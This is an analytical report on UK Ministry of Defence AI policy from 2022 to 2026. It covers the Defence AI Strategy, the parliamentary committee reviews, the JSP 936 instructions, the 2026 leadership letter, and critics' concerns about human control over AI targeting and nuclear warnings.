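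The strategy promises human political control of nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The promise covers the decision to use the weapons, but it would still allow AI to process the warnings a prime minister relied on. A prime minister could therefore have full control of the decision and still be badly misinformed. MOD also saw possible benefits, such as better modelling that might lower the risk of miscalculation.

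The strategy also tells policymakers to consider "extreme and even existential risks", without specifying them. The surrounding pages discuss new weapons of mass destruction, escalation at machine speed and disinformation that could paralyse national decision-making. In 2024 MOD said it was working with the government's new AI Safety Institute to understand threats from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. It also promised to consider applying the principles of the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the 2023 AI safety summit, more explicitly in its next AI policy. MOD named no project, budget or result for either step. The responsible-AI officers' 2025 report expressly leaves out the wider impacts of AI.

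### The Lords committee and the government's reply

The Lords committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. It had heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023), an article by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that itself gave evidence. The committee agreed in principle with the aim of being ambitious, safe and responsible. But it wrote in its online summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), that reality had not lived up to this aspiration. It also said it had not yet found the transparency and openness to challenge that the MOD claimed.

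The committee and the government disagreed most sharply over how to define a fully autonomous weapon. The committee wanted the term to cover any weapon that, once switched on, can find and choose targets and use lethal force against them without further input from its operator. The government refused, arguing that a definition based on what a weapon could do would ignore the controls on its use and might cover systems that never act autonomously in practice. It also feared that campaigners and other states would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which it called a threat to UK defence interests.

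The point about controls is fair, because the same weapon might be lawful in open sea and unlawful in a city. But defining "fully autonomous" weapons would not ban them. The government had also said publicly that the UK possesses none, and nobody outside MOD can check that statement without a definition. The ship's defences in MOD's example might well count as fully autonomous under the Lords' wording, depending on whether shooting down a missile is lethal force.

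The committee also asked the government to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Its members worried that users might mistake an AI tool's statistical correlations for facts, or that hackers might compromise the tool. The government responded by repeating its promise of human political control, which does not address these concerns.

The government conceded more on transparency, accepting that it had more to do and promising to publish the ethics panel's minutes, membership and terms of reference. When the committee asked it to extend the panel's remit to autonomous weapons, the government replied that the panel's terms of reference already covered them. If so, MOD did not use that remit in 2022, when it developed its weapons policy without the panel.

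The government concluded in its reply that "proceed with caution" mirrored its own approach. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* reported that critics thought the reply merely confirmed a course already decided on. *Proceed in Harmony*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, called the reply "a public relations document". It noted that the reply listed Israel among the UK's partners on military AI and promised to hold unethical users to account, when Israel was widely reported to be using machine learning to pick targets in Gaza.

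Drone Wars UK also accused the government of making no effort to engage states that disagreed with it. That goes too far, because the UK took part in the UN talks and in a 2023 summit on military AI with representatives from 100 countries, although many of the other initiatives in the reply did involve allies. The group's complaint that the reply contained little new was more justified. Even the most practical promise, detailed instructions for applying the five principles, was already in preparation. Drone Wars UK had long asked for such instructions and welcomed the promise.

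### From principles to instructions

MOD issued the instructions in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. Joint Service Publications set rules for the whole ministry, and this one covers all defence projects that include AI. It uses "must" for what is compulsory and "should" for good practice that staff are expected to follow as far as possible.

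The cover note softens this considerably. It describes the document as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. An organisation that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. That may be the only workable way to introduce rules for projects already under way, but it means that mandatory requirements can go unmet for a time, and the cover note sets no common deadline for meeting them.

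JSP 936 does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems. MOD reasons that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, and that developers can probably modify most concepts until humans have meaningful control. This approach follows from MOD's refusal to rule out ideas early. It also makes the quality of each assessment very important, and outsiders cannot easily judge that quality. The toolkit for assessing ethical risks is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a set of AI ethics cards for MOD project teams.

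The ethics panel's papers, which MOD did publish, are more candid about the work involved. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that "Responsible AI is not free", since organisations must budget for training, skills and technical assurance. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe the new senior officers as "in the foothills of this journey" and wondering how to find the resources to coordinate it.

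A year later, 17 organisations had such an officer, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. Each officer submits an annual statement with evidence that auditors can check. The October 2025 report summarises the first round of statements and describes the ministry's work on responsible AI as being at "a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority said they were not yet using AI. All the officers named a shortage of suitably qualified people as their main difficulty. Officers also found it hard to turn general policy into guidance for particular uses.

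Organisations manage most risks at the lowest appropriate level, but novel, higher-risk or contentious uses may need approval from very senior officials or ministers. The report does not say how often that has happened or how many systems have been assessed, changed or stopped, so readers cannot test its conclusion that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. It ends by urging MOD to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published version does not list them.

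## How the strategy was received and how far it was carried out

Companies that stood to win work from the strategy liked its promises when it was published in June 2022, before anyone could judge its results. Julian David, chief executive of the trade body techUK, called the strategy and the extra research money "a fantastic opportunity" for the British technology industry. ADS Group, another trade body, welcomed the strategy in *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy overview 2022* (2022). Faculty AI's head of defence, van der Lem (2022), praised "the scale and seriousness" of MOD's commitment in *Our response to the UK's Defence AI strategy*. Faculty AI later told MPs that some of the strategy's key assumptions were obsolete.

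Press coverage closely followed the MOD's announcement. Computer Weekly's *MoD sets out strategy to develop military AI with private sector* (2022) gave most prominence to the plan to work with companies and the commitment to lawful and ethical use. Say's *Strategy paper sets out AI plans for defence* (2022) highlighted the DAIC.

Campaigners were more interested in the weapons policy. Members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign gave it a mixed first reaction in Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*. They welcomed the MOD's acceptance that there should be limits on what machines do, and the end of an older British definition under which a fully autonomous weapon had to understand "higher level command intent". That definition had directed concern at science fiction rather than at weapons close to production.

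Critics mainly complained that "context-appropriate human involvement" could mean almost anything. They wanted MOD to address how long and over what area a weapon may operate, whether its users understand the target profile (the pattern that triggers it to fire), and whether a machine may fire on people automatically. MOD argued that everything depends on context, but this does not explain why it left such factors out, since it could have listed them without fixing a limit for any of them.

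The campaigners also objected that ministers had not consulted the public. MOD's consultation of experts was a different exercise.

Drone Wars UK's *Fine words, Few assurances* (December 2022) called MOD's approach to the hazards of AI "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment". The group suspected that MOD would use its ethical principles mainly to deflect criticism. It also rejected the argument that controls would hinder research, pointing out that governments already control encryption and nuclear, biological and chemical science. Encryption is the closest comparison because it is also largely software. Nuclear controls rely heavily on restricting materials such as uranium, and AI has no equivalent, although advanced chips come nearest.

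Defence scholars judged the strategy more favourably. Payne (2022), in *Bright Prospects*, found the benchmarks in MOD's vision "somewhat subjective", but thought they were best read as signs of genuine ambition and a drive to reform. He had two concerns about implementation. MOD's broad definition of AI might leave the reforms unfocused, and the UK wanted to develop AI alongside hypersonic missiles, a new fighter and new nuclear submarines while keeping a full range of forces. Payne later became the specialist adviser to the Defence Committee's inquiry, which looked for evidence that MOD had acted on its ambition.

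Simona Soare, who gave evidence to that inquiry, said in Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield* that the strategy had been very clear from the beginning about taking a principled approach. This is compatible with the campaigners' complaint, since MOD stated its intentions clearly but was vague about what they ruled out.

### The strategy's own checks on delivery

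In the strategy's last chapter, the Ministry of Defence set up four ways of checking that the work got done: formal responses from every part of defence, an implementation plan, an annual stocktake and a refresh after two years.

The responses were due within six months, by mid-December 2022, from the Front Line Commands, the other budget holders and the "functional owners" (senior officials in charge of activities that cut across defence, such as finance or intelligence). Each organisation then had to write its own AI plan or give AI a prominent place in its other plans.

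Two years after that deadline, the Defence Committee could not establish who had responded. Only the Army had published its own full AI strategy, in October 2023. The Navy had written an "Artificial Intelligence Adoption Roadmap" but kept it private. The MOD told the inquiry that the plans were "maturing rapidly" but did not describe any of them.

In March 2024, MPs on a Defence Committee sub-committee asked Copinger-Symes whether the other commands would publish strategies. He answered mostly for his own, Strategic Command, which he said would probably publish separate approaches for functions such as intelligence, logistics and medicine. The strategy let commands cover AI in other plans and did not require them to publish anything, so a command without a published AI strategy has not necessarily ignored its instructions. However, outsiders cannot tell whether such a command has a good private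 plan or no plan.

The implementation plan was supposed to solve this by setting out who would do what. The Second Permanent Secretary and the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff were to be responsible for it. Less than a week after the launch, the Labour peer Lord Browne called for the Defence Secretary or the Prime Minister to explain the implementation plans to Parliament, according to UNA-UK, a British group that supports the United Nations. In February 2024 Soare told MPs that an implementation plan existed but was not public, and she thought there was too little transparency about its progress. MOD would have good reason to withhold some parts, such as the timetable for a weapon, but an enemy would probably gain little from knowing who was responsible for the skills framework and when it was due.

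The same two leaders were to conduct the annual stocktake as co-chairs of the Defence Technology and Innovation Board, so they would be assessing work they were in charge of driving. The first stocktake should have taken place by the summer of 2023 and would have been obvious evidence to show the MPs, but the Defence Committee's account of the strategy's progress does not cite one.

MPs received a spoken summary of progress in March 2024, when the sub-committee's chair, Emma Lewell-Buck, asked ministers how they measured success. Jeremy Quin, who had launched the strategy as a minister, was by then one of the MPs hearing the evidence. Cartlidge replied that the most important output was more lethal and survivable equipment, and accepted that some of the results were hard to measure. He said one could record how AI affected the maintenance of a single type of helicopter, but that doing the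 same across defence was not straightforward. Lincoln claimed "substantial progress" on the actions under all four objectives and agreed to write to the MPs about them. He also chaired an AI delivery group, so the MOD was tracking the work.

Lewell-Buck was not satisfied with whatever Lincoln sent. In a Commons exchange after the inquiry, reproduced in Julian Lewis' *Defence Ministry Defence Artificial Intelligence*, she said MPs still lacked "a clear picture" of what the MOD was doing with AI.

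Drone Wars UK's *Military AI: MoD's timid approach to challenging ethical issues* (2023) used minutes of the ethics panel, obtained through freedom of information requests, to show that MOD's ethical guidance for AI projects was still in draft 14 months after the strategy. The minutes recorded that there was "not yet a distinct sense of a clear direction". MOD issued the finished policy 15 months later as JSP 936.

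The DAU was to lead a refresh of the strategy in the summer of 2024, but MOD appears never to have published a refreshed version. The general election that July made it an awkward time to publish policy, but that would explain a delay of only months. By December 2024 the new Labour government had not said whether it would revise or replace the strategy. In June 2026 the Ministry of Defence's web page for the strategy still offered the 2022 document, labelled as the work of Boris Johnson's government.

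### The Defence Committee's verdict

The Defence Committee's report of 10 January 2025 was the fullest outside assessment of the strategy. It drew on 22 written submissions to the sub-committee and three oral sessions held in February and March 2024. It did not cover the ethics of lethal weapons, on which the Lords had already reported.

The Defence Committee found that the strategy's ambitions were appropriate but that MOD had set out neither clear action plans nor ways to measure progress. Most contributors agreed with the priorities. Keith Dear thought the objectives were hard to disagree with but too vague for anyone to say whether MOD had achieved them. Even Palantir, which wanted MOD to move much faster, said the difficulty was implementation, not direction. MOD missed the deadline for the Secret cloud, one of the few dates the strategy had given.

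The Committee also adopted the phrase "say-do gap" from evidence it received. MOD described AI as a technology that would transform warfare, but still treated it as "a novelty or a niche interest". The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, supported this by contrasting the many speeches about AI with the very small number of AI contracts. The number of contracts is a weak measure, because MOD mostly buys AI as part of larger systems. The testimony that few AI applications had got beyond small experiments is much better evidence of a gap.

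The Committee also said that the lack of clear plans was suppressing investors' confidence and therefore the growth of the British industry. This claim was more certain than its evidence justified, since the consultancies KBR and Frazer-Nash had said only that MOD's lack of clarity about what it wanted "risks disincentivising" investment. Mikolaj Firlej of the University of Surrey did call the sector underinvested, with only a few smaller venture funds active in it, but this could have other causes, including the long wait for a sizeable order.

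The Committee's MPs wanted MOD to say whether the new government still supported the strategy, report progress on every objective and action, and explain how it would measure success. Some contributors had asked for a refresh, but Stringer argued that a refreshed strategy would always be out of date ("behind the drag curve"). As a compromise, the Committee wanted MOD to keep the strategy and adapt it continually.

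Stringer's objection is a good reason not to list which techniques are mature, since the list may be wrong within a year. It is a weaker reason to leave out the items the Committee found missing. A named owner, a deadline and a measure of success for the skills framework would not have become obsolete when OpenAI released a better model. A two-page list of such owners, deadlines and measures, updated every six months, would have been more useful than a second strategy.

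The House of Commons Defence Committee published the government's reply on 4 April 2025 as *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). In its announcement, carried in BATTLESPACE Updates' *PARLIAMENTARY QUESTIONS* (2025), the Committee repeated the January report's conclusions but did not say whether the reply had met them. MPs had asked for the most important items, the progress update and the action plan, as part of the government's response to the Strategic Defence Review, which was still under way.

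### The 2025 review

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 aimed to make the UK a "leading tech-enabled defence power" by 2035 and to spend at least 10% of the defence budget on new technologies each year, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' newsletter, *The Defence AI Digest* (2025). The review also recommended a protected fund for defence AI, which the 2022 strategy had lacked. The minister Maria Eagle accepted this and the review's other recommendations in a written answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025).

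Each command has to pay for AI by cutting something else. A protected fund would help with this, but it was slow to appear. In October 2025 another minister, Luke Pollard, reported "good progress" in an answer included in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), but he put off confirming the fund's scope until the government published its Defence Investment Plan.

That plan followed in mid-2026. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that it allocated over $6.6bn to autonomous systems by 2030. This figure should not be read as the AI budget. In 2024, Cartlidge had warned MPs against treating an earlier £4.5bn for drones as AI funding, since the money was for buying drones and AI had many other uses.

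### The 2026 letter and its promised successor

*Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter from the Ministry of Defence's leaders to everyone in defence dated 10 June 2026, called for the armed forces to be transformed. It announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or TF RAID, and promised a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI. John Healey, then Defence Secretary, signed it with four senior officials and officers, including the Chief of the Defence Staff, whom the Committee had wanted to take personal charge of the transformation.

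The taskforce has four jobs: combining intelligence from many sources, understanding the electromagnetic environment when an enemy is jamming signals, automating parts of military planning, and using swarms of uncrewed systems. In 2022 MOD had placed operational planning beyond even AI Next, but four years later it was giving the work to this taskforce, which was meant to get AI to the front line quickly.

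The letter does not mention the 2022 strategy, but many of its 22 actions would be familiar to anyone who had read it.

| Subject | 2022 strategy | 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Write an AI skills framework and create career paths | Update the Defence Skills Framework and propose career paths |
| Data | Build curated data sets and adopt standard formats | Speed up a shared "data mesh" at all classifications |
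| Classified computing | Secret cloud by the end of 2022, Above Secret by the end of 2024 | Frontier models at all classifications "as soon as possible" |
| Buying | Open architectures, no lock-in to one supplier, fewer barriers for small firms | Much the same |
| Trial to service | Smooth the path from proof of concept to purchase | Provide "a clear pipeline" from local experiments to shared systems |
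| Ethics and law | Five principles and a promise of detailed policy | "Develop MOD's legal and ethical framework" |
| Deterrence | Study how AI affects nuclear and other strategic risks | Assess how AI changes the risks and opportunities |

Repetition is not always a sign of failure, because skills and data need attention for as long as the technology changes. The skills entry also suggests that MOD at least had a framework to update. The promise of a pipeline is more worrying because it suggests that MOD still struggled to put successful trials into general use. The ethics entry is puzzling because MOD already had its five principles and JSP 936, and the letter does not explain what would be added to them.

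Some of the actions were new. Every major exercise was to include AI, and civil servants' annual objectives were to cover it. MOD would ask the US government for help getting access to the most capable American models. It would also work with the UK government's AI Security Institute to explore ways to evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". The letter's biggest omission was the diplomatic work under the strategy's fourth objective. It discusses allies as partners in developing AI, but not international rules or preventing the spread of military AI. It also does not mention the DAIC or the DAU.

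The signatories promised to set out "specific, measurable lines of effort" and "what we will do, by when". Only one of the 22 actions, for staff to take up existing AI training within a year, has a time limit, and none has a named owner. The new approach was meant to supply such details. Each area of defence would write its own action plan in response, much as in 2022 but without the six-month deadline.

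By early December 2026 the MOD did not appear to have published the new approach. The government had changed again that summer, when Andy Burnham became prime minister.

### Criticism in autumn 2026

The new government announced two partnerships before announcing a strategy. In August Burnham signed an agreement that gave the UK access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, so that British developers could train military systems on battlefield data. In September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy.

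Cole and Wilkinson, writing in October, thought that rapid investment could undermine security unless the government also made testing mandatory and was open about how it was using AI. JSP 936 already requires testing but sets no common deadline, so a deadline would be a new requirement. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, adds that MOD needs specialists who can judge whether an AI system works as intended, and that the system's behaviour can drift after delivery, so a test before purchase would not be enough.

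Cole and Wilkinson also worried about dependence on the United States, and reported fears in Westminster of an American "kill switch". In 2022 MOD expected some AI Next technology might have to come from suppliers in Britain. Its 2026 request for access to American models makes sense if those models are the best available, but it increases the dependence.

Others focused on human control. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* describes a hypothetical commander who has minutes to respond when software reports an approaching tank, which turns out to be a school bus. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) discusses an American missile strike that hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed at least 157 people. It quotes a Bloomberg investigation in which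 officials said some American staff had expected their AI targeting system to flag out-of-date intelligence.

The UK, which did not carry out the Minab attack, is building a comparable system, the Digital Targeting Web, which will use AI to rank targets and match them to weapons. The attack exposes a weakness in human-machine teaming, the MOD's default approach since 2022. If staff assume that the software checks the data, and its makers assume that staff do, a person can approve every target without anyone having checked the data. Drone Wars UK concludes that the military must resist the rush to AI altogether. The case more directly supports a narrower rule, that someone must have the job of checking the data and enough time to do it.

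According to the same article, the taskforce received £100m and exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls". The exemptions could speed up procurement, which usually takes years, but they would be much more troubling if they also covered the risk assessments in JSP 936. The article does not specify which controls ministers lifted. It also reports that MOD had replaced its AI Ethics Advisory Panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. Drone Wars UK took the new name as evidence that MOD preferred experts to ethics. However, the old panel was also full of experts, so the new group's membership and terms of reference would be better evidence than its name.

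Secrecy made these questions harder to settle. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) listed secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards among the threats to human control. Drone Wars UK compiled its own list of 26 MOD programmes developing AI for warfare, and said the MOD had refused to give it any details of three in the Royal Air Force.

MOD also kept no central record of where staff had used AI in policy documents and left individuals to verify the AI's output, according to a freedom of information response that Thomas (2026) reported on 13 November in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. Pollard had stated MOD's position in April, saying that officials could draft policy and legislation with approved tools but remained responsible for the result (Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026).

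That is a reasonable rule for a single document, since an official who signs a paper should answer for its mistakes no matter who or what drafted it. But without a record of which papers AI helped to write, MOD cannot check later how often its officials missed an error.
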